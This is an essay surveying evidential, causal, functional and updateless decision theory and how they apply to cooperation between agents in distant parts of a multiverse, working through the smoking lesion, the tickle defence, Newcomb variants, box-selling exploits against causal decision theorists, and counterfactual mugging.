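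Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) defends EDT against causal theories. Ahmed argues that the two can really conflict in prisoner's dilemmas, and adds the example of large elections, which Neal discusses. One vote hardly ever changes the result, but one person's decision to vote is evidence that others with the same politics will vote too.

Oesterheld combined these arguments with the cosmology and asked what cooperating would involve in practice. The reasoning also appears in machine learning, where *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes artificial agents that treat their own deliberation as evidence about agents who seem to deliberate similarly.

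### Helping agents who cannot help back

Two parties to an ordinary bargain must each be able to do something for the other. Evidential cooperation needs less than this, as a circle of three agents shows. A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. Each agent can either give 5 to the one it can help or keep 2 for itself. (The payoffs come from a six-player version in Oesterheld.) A's own payoff looks like this:

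| | C helps A | C keeps its 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps B** | 5 | 0 |
| **A keeps its 2** | 7 | 2 |

The table omits B's choice because nothing B does can benefit or harm A. A still has an evidential reason to help B, because C is in the same position toward A as A is toward B. If A thinks "B can never help me, so I'll keep my 2", C can think the same about A. If Δ is the correlation between A's choice and C's, A gives up 2 by helping B but raises the amount it expects to receive from C by 5Δ, so A should help when Δ exceeds 0.4. If all three help, each gets 5, and if none does, each gets 2.

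Repeated play could in principle support cooperation by causal means. If A stopped helping B, B could stop helping C, and C could stop helping A. But every agent would have to pass the punishment on, and the chain breaks more easily with more players. In the evidential argument, A's choice needs to correlate only with the choice of the agent who can help A, however many others there are. The argument also doesn't require a second round, which agents in separate regions of a multiverse would never get.

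Oesterheld gives the example of Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and believes that no computation can produce it. Luca also believes in purely computational universes whose inhabitants reason about dilemmas much as he does. They can do nothing that he values, but he could serve their goals in his own world with very little sacrifice. Oesterheld thinks he should, because that makes it more likely that agents whom Luca cannot help will serve Luca's goals. The condition that both sides must be able to help each other therefore applies to the cooperating group as a whole, not to every pair of members.

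Cooperation is less secure when agents form a line than when they form a circle. Imagine civilisations ranked by strength, each able to spare or destroy the weaker ones it meets. A civilisation that doesn't know its rank has some reason to spare the weak, since a stronger one may be deciding whether to spare it in the same way. But if the strongest knows its rank, its mercy is no longer evidence that a stronger civilisation will spare it, because there is none. The second strongest can foresee this and may lose its own reason for mercy, and so on down the ranking. The evidential reason to cooperate can therefore unravel if every civilisation knows its rank.

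### Why not exempt oneself?

If an agent's choice is evidence about what others choose, the agent might hope to pick the rule that suits it best. Oesterheld considers a player called Dennis who adopts the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". If everybody followed it, Dennis would benefit from the others' cooperation without cooperating himself.

Dennis exempts himself because he benefits from doing so, not because of his name. A similar reasoner called Dana would have the same motive to write her own name into the rule. In the three-agent circle, A hopes to get 7 by exempting itself, but if C reasons the same way and also exempts itself, A gets 2.

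What we can infer about other people from an act depends on why the agent did it. Someone who bandages her right arm because it is bleeding can infer that a man with a bleeding left arm will probably bandage his left. Likewise, a player who cooperates for superrational reasons gains no evidence about the choices of nineteen others who are known to find superrationality ridiculous. Oesterheld admits that nobody has a general method for deciding which features of a choice carry over to other agents. He compares this problem to stating the maxim behind an act in Kant's ethics.

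The only agents a cooperator can exclude without losing anything are those who never cooperate on these grounds, because other cooperators can adopt the same rule without excluding her. If she excludes anyone else, for example by refusing to help agents too weak to repay her, her choice is evidence that someone else is using a rule that excludes her.

### The contrast with acausal trade

Acausal trade, in which the parties model each other, works differently. Each can adopt a policy of cooperating if and only if the other does, which resembles a bargain with penalties for breaking it. But the reasoning is circular, because to predict what B will do, A has to work out what B predicts A will do, which depends on what A predicts about B. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues showed in 2014 that programs able to read each other's code can sometimes avoid this circularity and cooperate.

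Evidential cooperators avoid the loop of modelling each other's decisions because they take the resemblance between them as given. Oesterheld therefore regards superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which what the agents know implies the correlation directly, and he thinks people can act on it now. But a human cooperator can't make her help conditional on a particular stranger's good behaviour, so she has to rely on the strength of the correlation across the whole population.

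### When a gene causes both the act and the disease

The oldest objection to evidential reasoning is that EDT seems to advise people to avoid harmless acts that are merely symptoms of something bad, as in the smoking lesion. Nozick raised cases of this kind in 1969. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2010 version, which Oesterheld reproduces, chewing gum protects against fatal throat abscesses, but a gene that makes people highly susceptible to the abscesses also makes them chew gum.

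| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Chew gum** | 89% die | 8% die |
| **Don't chew** | 99% die | 11% die |

Chewing saves ten people in a hundred among those with the gene and three in a hundred among those without it. Now suppose that 90% of chewers have the gene and 10% of non-chewers do. The death rates in the two groups are

$$\text{chewers: } 0.9 \times 0.89 + 0.1 \times 0.08 = 0.809$$

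$$\text{non-chewers: } 0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.11 = 0.198$$

A naive EDT agent conditions only on the act, compares an 80.9% risk of death if it chews with 19.8% if it doesn't, and leaves the gum alone. It loses the gum's protection without changing its genes. It would make the same mistake with a much weaker correlation, since if 10% of non-chewers have the gene, any share above about 15% among chewers is enough. A CDT agent chews whatever its credence *g* that it has the gene, because chewing lowers its risk of death by 0.03 + 0.07*g*.

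*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes judging such advice by how a population would fare if every member had to follow the same decision theory. If half the population has the gene, 48.5% die when everyone chews and 55% when nobody does, so the naive advice against chewing is bad by this standard. The standard favors cooperation in a donation game, because a population of cooperators does better than a population of defectors, but a causalist will answer that no single agent decides for a population.

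The objection threatens the case for cooperating because, if it is a mistake to count one's act as evidence about one's genes, it may also be a mistake to count it as evidence about what distant strangers do.

### The tickle defence

Eells's point about Newcomb's problem, that an agent who knows its own desires may learn nothing further from its choice, applies here too. Say that the gene works by producing a craving for gum, and that in the study everyone with the craving chewed and nobody else did. Then 90% of people who crave gum have the gene, and 10% of the rest. An agent deciding whether to chew already knows if she has the craving, which is the "tickle" of the defence's name. Her risk of death is then:

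| | Chews | Doesn't chew |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the craving** | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| **Doesn't have it** | 16.1% | 19.8% |

Chewing is the better news in both rows, so EDT recommends it. The naive calculation compared the top left cell with the bottom right one, as if an agent could move from one row to the other by not chewing. The craving is bad news, but she already knows about it, so chewing adds no further bad news. Oesterheld compares this with knowing that a sprinkler has watered a lawn, in which case the wet grass is no longer evidence of rain.

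The defence is correct for cases like this, provided that the gene acts through beliefs or desires and the agent knows them well enough. Neal finds the defence "perhaps too clever", since nearly everyone judges that one should smoke in the lesion case without thinking about tickles. That is a fair point about where our judgement comes from, but it doesn't show that EDT gives the wrong answer.

He gives a better example with a different kind of lesion. Suppose everyone enjoys smoking and knows that it is harmless and that a lesion explains its correlation with cancer. Everyone then has the same beliefs and desires, so the lesion can only affect which decision theory a person finds convincing. People with the lesion tend to accept CDT and smoke, while those without it tend to abstain. No craving reveals the lesion in advance, so deciding to smoke is new evidence of having it, and EDT seems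 to imply that one shouldn't smoke.

Ahmed had called this sort of lesion absurd because a realistic one would also make people smoke who had never heard of the correlation, and for them CDT and EDT agree. Eells dismissed it because rational agents all use the correct decision rule, which leaves the lesion nothing to influence. Neal answers Ahmed that we can just as easily imagine a population in which everybody has heard of the correlation. Against Eells, fifty-seven years of argument over Newcomb's problem suggest that careful people can be wrong about decision theory for decades. Neal's position is stronger in both exchanges, since he only needs the case to be conceivable. He adds that an EDT agent in this position would pay for a test that revealed whether it had the lesion, and would then smoke whatever the result. Ahmed answers a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem by arguing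 that the test changes what the act is a symptom of, so the agent faces a different problem afterwards.

There is some tension in Ahmed's own position here, which Neal points out. When Ahmed turns to the prisoner's dilemma he argues that the tickle defence does not remove the correlation, because two prisoners may share a process of deliberation, and neither can know where it leads until she has decided. An evidentialist who cooperates on these grounds has allowed that an act can reveal something that no earlier inclination did. It is then hard to insist that a lesion could never be the thing revealed. (Whether self-knowledge would weaken the correlation with distant agents depends on where that correlation comes from.)

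Oesterheld also distinguishes the medical cases from cooperation without appealing to tickles. In the medical cases one physical thing causes both the act and the disease, whereas similar reasoners choose alike because they run similar decision algorithms, a link he regards as logical. Several decision theories, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and one by Wolfgang Spohn, use this difference to recommend both chewing gum and cooperating. Neal would dispute the contrast, at least for human prisoners, whose choices he thinks match because of shared influences such as education. Civilisations that never had contact have no education in common, so his explanation fits them less well. But relying on the distinction means giving up EDT, because EDT counts both kinds of link as evidence.

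### Paying to dilute bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case in which the tickle defence fails. Kidnappers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will release their prisoner, John, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, they show him a light in each of two rounds. After tails, the light is red with probability 90% and otherwise green. After heads, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay a dollar to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red, and he is now looking at a red light.

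Paying can't affect the coin. But if John is someone who pays, red lights are more common in his life, and each one is weaker evidence that he will be tortured. In a refined version, where the light's brightness also varies so that no two rounds look the same, his credence that he will be tortured is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 87% if he does. Under EDT, he should therefore pay if he minds torture enough, even though people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. Under CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar.

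No prior feeling screens off the evidence here, because John's actual choice is what weakens the signal. Requiring an agent to still favour its act once it knows it has chosen it would probably change EDT's verdict, but Isaacs and Levinstein object that such requirements sometimes forbid every option. Ahmed prefers to reserve the charge of behaving like an ostrich for theories that would recommend a pill to make one believe that all is well, which EDT does not. Even if he is right about the charge, John still loses a dollar and gains nothing.

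The paper notes that John's two rounds could be replaced with a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike. An agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its copy has the same certainty, but when the copies cooperate, each receives money it would otherwise have gone without, whereas when the twins pay, all that changes is how often they see a red light. FDT recommends cooperating with a copy but not paying for the light, so one can reject EDT's recommendation to John and still cooperate. It is then hard to keep the second premise in its general form, that all evidence about the outcomes one cares about should count in a decision.

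## The causal case for defecting

Causalists reject the second premise of the evidential argument. They accept that cooperating would be good news about distant strangers, but deny that this is a reason to cooperate, because they think a cooperator gives up something real and gets only good news in return.

### What an agent's choice changes

Allan Gibbard and William Harper published an early version of CDT in 1978, building on a suggestion that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to Lewis. In place of the credence in a state given the act, they used the credence in a conditional about what the act would bring:

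$$U(a) = \sum_{S} P(\text{if } a \text{ were done, } S \text{ would hold})\; u(a \wedge S)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between evidence and influence with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, but it does not influence the second toss. Placing the coin heads up on the first toss would not help someone who wanted heads on the second. Causalists think that a cooperator's choice is likewise evidence that people like her tend to cooperate, but that she cannot make them cooperate by cooperating herself.

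Take the suffering-reducer from Oesterheld's example, who can produce 1 unit for her own values or 100 for those of distant agents. Let *X* be everything that the other agents in the multiverse produce for her values. No signal passes between her and them, so "if I cooperated, they would produce *X*" is exactly as probable as "if I defected, they would produce *X*". Therefore

$$U(\text{defect}) = E[X] + 1$$

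$$U(\text{cooperate}) = E[X]$$

where *E*[*X*] is her expectation of *X* before she takes her own choice as evidence. Lewis's formula gives the same result, because each of his dependency hypotheses fixes a value of *X* that her act leaves alone. Whether *X* is nothing or a billion, defecting adds 1 to it.

In the earlier calculation for a million agents, cooperating had an expected gain of 10,000 and an expected loss of 1,001. A causalist excludes the gain because the agent's cooperation does not cause it. She also excludes 1,000 of the loss because the agent's choice does not change what other suffering-reducers do. Only the agent's own sacrifice of 1 remains. A larger population or a closer resemblance between agents would change only the excluded figures.

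James Joyce, another leading causalist, illustrates this reasoning with a version of Newcomb's problem, quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018). A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. Last Friday he deposited a million dollars in your account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept it. Refusing cannot change your balance. Your choice likewise cannot change whether distant agents help you, though in their case you never find out whether they did.

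In Newcomb's problem, the deposit comes before the choice, but the argument does not depend on that order. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the forecast could come at the same time as the choice or even afterwards, as long as the choice had no effect on it. So it makes no difference whether the distant agents decided long ago or have yet to be born.

Some two-boxers think this case should not rest on causal dominance. *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2018) gives counterexamples to the principle that one should never choose a causally dominated act, then defends two-boxing by a different argument. One can therefore reject the principle without being committed to one-boxing or to cooperating with distant agents.

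### Valuing what the strangers value

CDT does not specify what an agent should want. The suffering-reducer defects because she values the happy society, with its art and science, only as a means of getting help. Suppose she instead weights each unit of the strangers' values at *w* and each unit of her own at 1. Building the society is then worth 100*w* to her, and she should build it whenever *w* exceeds 0.01.

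She no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma. In the two-player version, where each player has the same choice between 1 and 100, her new payoffs if both players' values count equally are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 200 | 101 |
| **She defects** | 101 | 2 |

Cooperating is better by 99 in both columns, so the dominance argument now favours it. A causalist with impartial ends can cooperate without judging how closely the other agent resembles her. She would also help an agent who was certain to defect, or one who reasoned nothing like her.

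Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar point about two prisoners who are clones. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. A prisoner who minds the other's sentence as much as her own wants to minimize their total. If the other stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a causalist who cares enough about her clone stays silent. Schwarz suspects that evolution may have produced cooperation in this way, by shaping what creatures care about rather than their decision theory.

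This doesn't help an agent for whom *w* is zero. Someone who thinks that art has no value while anyone suffers has no causal reason to produce it, though the evidential argument was supposed to give even her a reason. Impartial ends can make cooperation rational, but they do so by removing the conflict that made the dilemma interesting.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have a well-known retort to two-boxers, which asks why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Lewis took the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* from this retort, and it also applies to the distant dilemma. In the two-player example, each player gets 100 if both follow EDT and expect to match each other, and 1 if both follow CDT.

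Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had already concluded that someone who predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis prefers "pre-reward", since the money is in place before the choice and the choice does not earn it.

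Lewis then asks whether one-boxers should also accept that a good enough predictor could enrich irrational people, whatever rationality turns out to be. He imagines that the predictor changes the rule and now leaves the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. The subject knows the new rule and trusts the predictor.

Under EDT, each of the three possibilities leads to a contradiction. If taking one box is irrational, the subject expects the million if she takes one box and an empty box if she takes both, so taking one box is better news and therefore rational. If taking both is irrational, she expects the million if she takes both, so taking both is rational. If the two choices tie, the predictor never leaves a million, so taking both is better by a thousand and the choices don't tie.

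So nobody can set up a game in which EDT's followers foresee that their rationality will keep them poor in this way. If they foresaw that one choice led to riches, EDT would recommend it. Lewis concludes that the argument is a standoff: two-boxers can consistently say that their poverty proves nothing, and one-boxers can consistently disagree. *Richness and rationality* also argues that the taunt doesn't settle the debate.

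#### When nobody hands out the reward

Lewis's answer sounds most convincing when someone has designed the game to favour one choice. The predictor in Newcomb's problem fills boxes according to a rule about the subject's choice, and a rule that favours one-boxers looks like a bias against two-boxers. The multiverse-wide dilemma has no such predictor. The distant agents don't inspect anyone's decision theory, and they help defectors as readily as cooperators. A lone defector in the two-player example gets 101, more than anyone else, so it would be odd to say that the other player had reserved its help for the irrational.

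A population of causalists stays poor because its own members defect. Each could have produced 100 units of value for another agent's values, but produced 1 unit for its own instead. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can blame an outsider who penalizes their theory, but these causalists can't, and in this respect the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" has more force against them.

But Lewis's answer also claims that the agent was never in a position to choose the million. This claim doesn't depend on a predictor, so it applies here too. The suffering-reducer can add 1 to whatever the others give or add nothing, but she can't choose to receive 100 from them. The causalist can say that cooperators are richer because the others they deal with are more generous, and that any one cooperator would have been richer still by defecting.

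In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) has a fictional two-boxer develop this answer into a new causalist theory. She concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create over the long run, and that the wealth they end up with is a poor guide. If we count only what an agent values, the suffering-reducer creates 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating, so this standard favours defecting. Evidentialists will rightly reply that it excludes the gains in dispute, but their own standard counts gains the agent did nothing to produce, so neither side can use its measure of success to convince the other.

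#### Success in other problems

One-boxers who argue from the fact that they end up richer also have to explain why EDT does badly in other cases. Greene discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor is as accurate as before, but the agent can see whether the million is there.

When an EDT agent sees that the box is full, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in it. She takes both boxes, because that brings her 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000. If she sees that the box is empty, she also takes both, and gets 1,000 instead of nothing. A good predictor foresees this and usually leaves the box empty. EDT agents therefore tend to get 1,000, as CDT agents do, while people who would leave the thousand even after seeing the million tend to get the million.

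The players in Oesterheld's story of the postal worker lost their reason to cooperate in the same way. People who follow EDT therefore sometimes have to be ignorant to do well, which is awkward because EDT's supporters defend it by pointing to its success.

Greene wants a theory that does well in both versions. He proposes testing decision theories as a pharmacist tests drugs, by varying one thing and recording the effect, and he thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, two-boxing causes the agent to get a thousand more. But if she varies the agent's decision theory before the prediction, having a one-boxing theory causes the agent to end up far richer.

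It is harder to get the second result in the multiverse. Changing one agent's theory alters a Newcomb predictor's forecast, but it has no effect on agents in regions that nothing from here can reach. An experimenter would have to replace the theory in the whole population at once before any individual gained by it. (Binding oneself in advance raises the same difficulty for a causal agent.)

Schwarz doubts that there is a neutral measure of success. Someone already looking at two full boxes gets a thousand more by taking both, but someone designing an agent to face such choices all its life might want it to take only one. If the world contained people who punished followers of some theory, the designer would have good reason to avoid that theory, whatever its merits.

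### Why no experiment can settle it

Suppose a thousand pairs of twins play Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma. When both twins in a pair cooperate, each gets 1,000,000, and when both defect, each gets 1,000. Neither result will surprise an evidentialist or a causalist. If they start with the same information, they expect the same payoff for cooperators and the same payoff for defectors.

They disagree about what a cooperator would have received if she had defected. The causalist holds the twin's choice fixed and answers 1,001,000. Someone who holds the resemblance fixed, as Horgan proposed for the predictor's accuracy, answers 1,000. An evidentialist may accept the causalist's answer but deny that it should guide the choice. Nobody can observe the result of an act that nobody performed, so no record of payoffs, however long, counts against any of these positions.

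Assigning the choices at random would not settle the dispute. If each twin had to follow the toss of her own coin, their choices would no longer match, and defecting would bring an extra thousand on average. The evidentialist expects this too, because one twin's coin toss is no evidence of the other's. Greene allows for an experiment that holds the prediction fixed, which favours two-boxing, and one that lets the prediction vary with the choice, which favours one-boxing. The two sides agree on the results of both experiments but disagree about which one measures what a rational agent should care about.

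Ordinary English sometimes lets the past vary with the present, which might help us decide which conditional is correct. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about sleeping for eight hours who says, "If I had got up at six, I would have gone to bed at ten." We readily accept this, although getting up early doesn't cause an early night. But the paper grants that Gibbard and Harper may simply stipulate the kind of conditional they mean. The question is then whether that kind should guide action, which was the original dispute. Schwarz, who thinks FDT's advice is insane in several cases, likewise concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

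Agents in the multiverse can't check even the predictions that everyone agrees on. A cooperator will never learn how many distant agents cooperated, let alone how many would have cooperated if she had defected.

Philosophers remain divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31% towards taking one. Specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes more clearly in the 2009 survey, by about 61% to 26%. Causalism is therefore the leading view among specialists, but far from a consensus. Neither survey asked about multiverse-wide dilemmas, where the absence of a predictor or an impartial concern for others might change some answers.

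### Selling boxes to a causalist

Two-boxers never lose money in Newcomb's problem, since they gain at least a thousand dollars. But *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a game in which a causal decision theorist chooses to pay and loses money on average.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her predictions are 75% accurate. If he buys a box, it has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so he gets back only $0.75 on average for his $1, and an EDT agent therefore buys nothing.

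A CDT agent uses his credences about the boxes from before he takes his choice into account. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would buy the first box and the second, and *p*₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to

$$2p_0 + p_1 + p_2 = 1 + p_0 \geq 1$$

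so at least one of the boxes has a probability of one half or more of being full. By his reckoning that box is worth at least $1.50 and costs $1, so he buys a box in the expectation of gaining at least $0.50. Once he has paid, he takes the purchase into account, agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty, and regrets buying it.

The second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit himself to refusing the boxes, and he knows that, as a CDT agent, he will buy one. He assesses that future purchase as he would a stranger's and expects to lose $0.25 on it. So he pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

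The seller would be right half the time by guessing which box the buyer will take, and she can profit from any higher accuracy by adjusting the prize. With 55% accuracy, she could put in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer would expect to gain at least $0.05 but would lose about $0.055 on average. Causalists might deny that anyone could predict them well enough, but people are often this predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played some 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had reportedly won 61% more often than it had lost.

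A buyer could escape the original scheme by tossing a coin to choose a box, if the seller couldn't predict the toss, but CDT never requires him to do this. The seller could also watch for the coin and empty both boxes if the buyer used it. Tossing it would then cause the buyer a loss, so a CDT agent would go back to choosing without it.

Another reply is that an agent may reasonably want different things at different times. In Newcomb's problem, CDT agents would pay to bind themselves to one-boxing before the predictor examines them, but they take both boxes afterwards. EDT agents reverse in a similar way in the transparent version once they have looked into the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept these examples, but in each of them something happens in between that changes what the agent can influence or learn by choosing. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday. The reply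 also does not address the expected loss in the one-day version.

A causalist can instead modify the theory. If he follows on Tuesday the policy he would have chosen on Monday, he avoids the sure loss but still buys a box in the one-day game. He does better if he considers several sets of credences, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judges each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. He then buys neither box, and he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because taking both is better on every set.

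Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* revises CDT for a related kind of case. In Death in Damascus, a traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus, knowing that Death has predicted the choice and is waiting in the predicted city. In Gallow's version, Death is in Damascus with probability 90% if the traveller goes to Damascus, and in Aleppo with probability 60% if the traveller goes to Aleppo. Standard CDT favours Aleppo until the traveller is more than 80% confident of going there, and then favours Damascus. Gallow's theory lets an agent consider what a choice indicates about how much good it would do, but not what it indicates about how good things already were.

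The box sale and Death in Damascus cause trouble for CDT because which option is best depends on how likely the agent thinks he is to take each one. In a multiverse-wide dilemma, the suffering-reducer does better by 1 if she defects, however likely she thinks she is to defect. She can therefore treat Oesterheld and Conitzer's game as a decisive objection to standard CDT, adopt either the cautious use of several credences or Gallow's revision, and still defect against distant agents.

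## The functional and updateless case for cooperating

Some writers, including FDT's supporters, reject both CDT and EDT because they think an agent decides something more general than her own act. On this view, if a stranger in another region runs the same procedure as the suffering-reducer, both act on the procedure's single output rather than making two decisions that happen to match.

### One output in many places

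*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) set out an early form of this position, and FDT grew out of it. Wei Dai had published a related proposal, now called updateless decision theory (UDT), on LessWrong in 2009. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, 2015) explains that a UDT agent cooperates with her copy for the same reason an FDT agent does.

Yudkowsky argues that the rival theories make agents imagine worlds that visibly contradict themselves. If Newcomb's predictor has run an exact simulation of a CDT agent, then when she imagines taking one box and finding it empty, she imagines the same computation giving two different answers. Schwarz denies that causalists have to imagine anything impossible, because an agent who imagines taking one box can also suppose that her decision function outputs "one box". That is a fair answer when the predictor is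 fallible, but with an exact simulation she must also suppose that the simulation went wrong.

### Common cause and common computation

If two things match but can't affect each other, we usually look for a common cause. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a pair of calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both and knows that they work, but she hasn't calculated the product. She has heard that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and gives each answer a 50% chance.

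She should give a 50% chance to both displays showing 669,186, because both depend on the same fact of arithmetic, which she doesn't yet know. If the calculators were linked only by the factory that built them, she would already have learned everything relevant about that link from her inspection. She should then treat the displays like two separate coin tosses, with a 25% chance that both show 669,186.

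Yudkowsky therefore gives the output of a computation its own place in a causal diagram, and does the same for an agent's decision. For two agents who compute the same answer, the diagram is:

```
     +-- output of procedure --+
     v                         v
choice here             choice far away
```

The chewing-gum gene gives a different one:

```
output of procedure --> chews gum --> abscess
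                            ^            ^
                            +--- gene ---+
```

An FDT agent supposes that the procedure has a different output and follows the arrows from there. In the first diagram, both choices change. In the second, no arrow leads from the procedure to the gene, so her chance of carrying it is the same whether she chews or not. She chews because it protects her. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) makes the same point about smoking.

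Yudkowsky makes the case harder by supposing that the gene affects how people decide. People without it run an evidential procedure and avoid gum, while people with it run another procedure and chew. (Neal's lesion works the same way, affecting only which decision theory a person finds convincing.) The gene determines which procedure a person runs, but not what that procedure outputs. If the carriers' procedure had output "avoid gum", all the carriers would have avoided it. Avoiding gum would then not have indicated that a person lacked the gene, and more carriers would have had abscesses. A carrier who hopes that avoiding gum will be evidence that she lacks the gene is imagining that her own choice changes while everyone else running her procedure still chews.

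In the two-player example, where an agent gives up 1 to provide 100, let *c* be the suffering-reducer's credence that the artistic agent runs her procedure. If she cooperates, she gives up 1 and expects to gain 100*c*, so she cooperates when *c* exceeds 1/100. EDT sets the same threshold for Δ, but Δ can include links that FDT ignores. Suppose Δ is 0.015, and two-thirds of it comes from a temperament that evolution tends to give intelligent species and that influences choices as the gene does. An EDT agent expects to gain 1.5 by giving up 1, so she cooperates. An FDT agent counts only the remaining 0.005 and expects to gain 0.5, so she defects.

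In a large population, ignoring such links can also favour cooperation. In the earlier case, the correlation was 0.01 with agents who share one's values and 0.00005 with the rest. Cooperating was a mistake because the ratio, 0.005, was below 1/100. If four-fifths of the first correlation came from a shared temperament and none of the second did, an FDT agent would compare 0.002 with 0.00005. The ratio would rise to 0.025, and cooperating would be the better choice.

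### When two minds run the same procedure

An exact copy runs the agent's decision procedure, but a distant civilisation will differ from us in almost every way. A functional decision theorist therefore needs to know which differences affect whether it runs the same procedure.

Some differences between two agents clearly don't matter. Yudkowsky imagines that Andy faces Newcomb's problem in a room with green walls, while a simulation of him faces it in a room with blue ones. We would expect both to make the same choice, because the colour has nothing to do with their reasons. Two minds also don't need to go through the same steps to run the same computation. When the young Gauss was told to add the numbers from 1 to 100, he saw at once that the answer was 5,050, and adding them one by one would have given the same result. Yudkowsky also treats two people, Mary and Norman, as running one computation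 if each works out what would best serve their own interests.

He has more trouble with predictions that are reliable but not certain. He represents these with an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, and calls his reasons for doing so "somewhat ad-hoc". The method helps even less with distant strangers who reason somewhat alike, because neither is predicting the other and there is no reason to draw the arrow one way rather than the other.

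Differences in values raise a more serious difficulty. In the smoking lesion as Yudkowsky and Soares formalise it, the lesion gives people a taste for smoking, so people with and without the lesion have different utility functions. Yudkowsky and Soares treat these people as running different decision functions. When an agent with the taste considers refraining, she holds the other function's output fixed. The suffering-reducer and the artistic agent also have different utility functions. If that means they run different procedures with unconnected outputs, neither has a functional reason to cooperate.

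A defender can answer that the suffering-reducer and the artistic agent share something more abstract, such as a rule that takes an agent's values as input and returns an act. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy, a mapping from observations to acts, though they set it aside for simplicity. If an agent's values can be part of the input, as in Yudkowsky's example of Mary and Norman, the suffering-reducer's policy can be "help others when you give up little by doing so", and the artistic agent can follow it too. The formula doesn't determine which description is correct, but the case for cooperating with agents who have different values depends on it.

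This is part of a larger problem. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT has no method for working out what depends on a procedure's output. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls this FDT's "epistemic problem", because nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could discover these dependencies. An evidentialist has to estimate a correlation, which is already hard, but a functional decision theorist also has to know how much of it comes from shared computation.

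### Choosing as if the news had not arrived

According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, FDT differs from CDT in two ways. The agent chooses a decision rule instead of a single act, and she uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one. The first change is enough for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because the rule an agent follows physically affects the forecast. It is not enough for cooperation between agents who never interact, because the rule one agent adopts has no physical effect on the others. But choosing a rule instead of an act does change how an agent responds to information.

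Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once she is in the city, she gains nothing by paying, so neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent would pay. Both know this about themselves, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so she can honestly promise to, and she survives.

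In counterfactual mugging, the agent who pays hasn't even received a benefit. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts she would have paid on tails. The agent must decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay when asked** | +10,000 | −100 | +4,950 |
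| **Refuse** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

EDT and CDT agents both take the tails result into account, compare losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuse. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before the toss, so she pays. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If his forecast is right with probability *r*, the policy of paying is worth more than refusing when 5,000 × (2*r* − 1) exceeds 50, or when *r* exceeds 0.505.

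When an updateless agent is asked for $100, she learns which part of her policy to carry out, but she still gives weight to the possibility that the coin landed heads. In a large enough multiverse, she might also have near-copies for whom it did. If she cares about their money as much as her own, paying is ordinary cooperation with them, and an EDT agent with the same concern would pay too.

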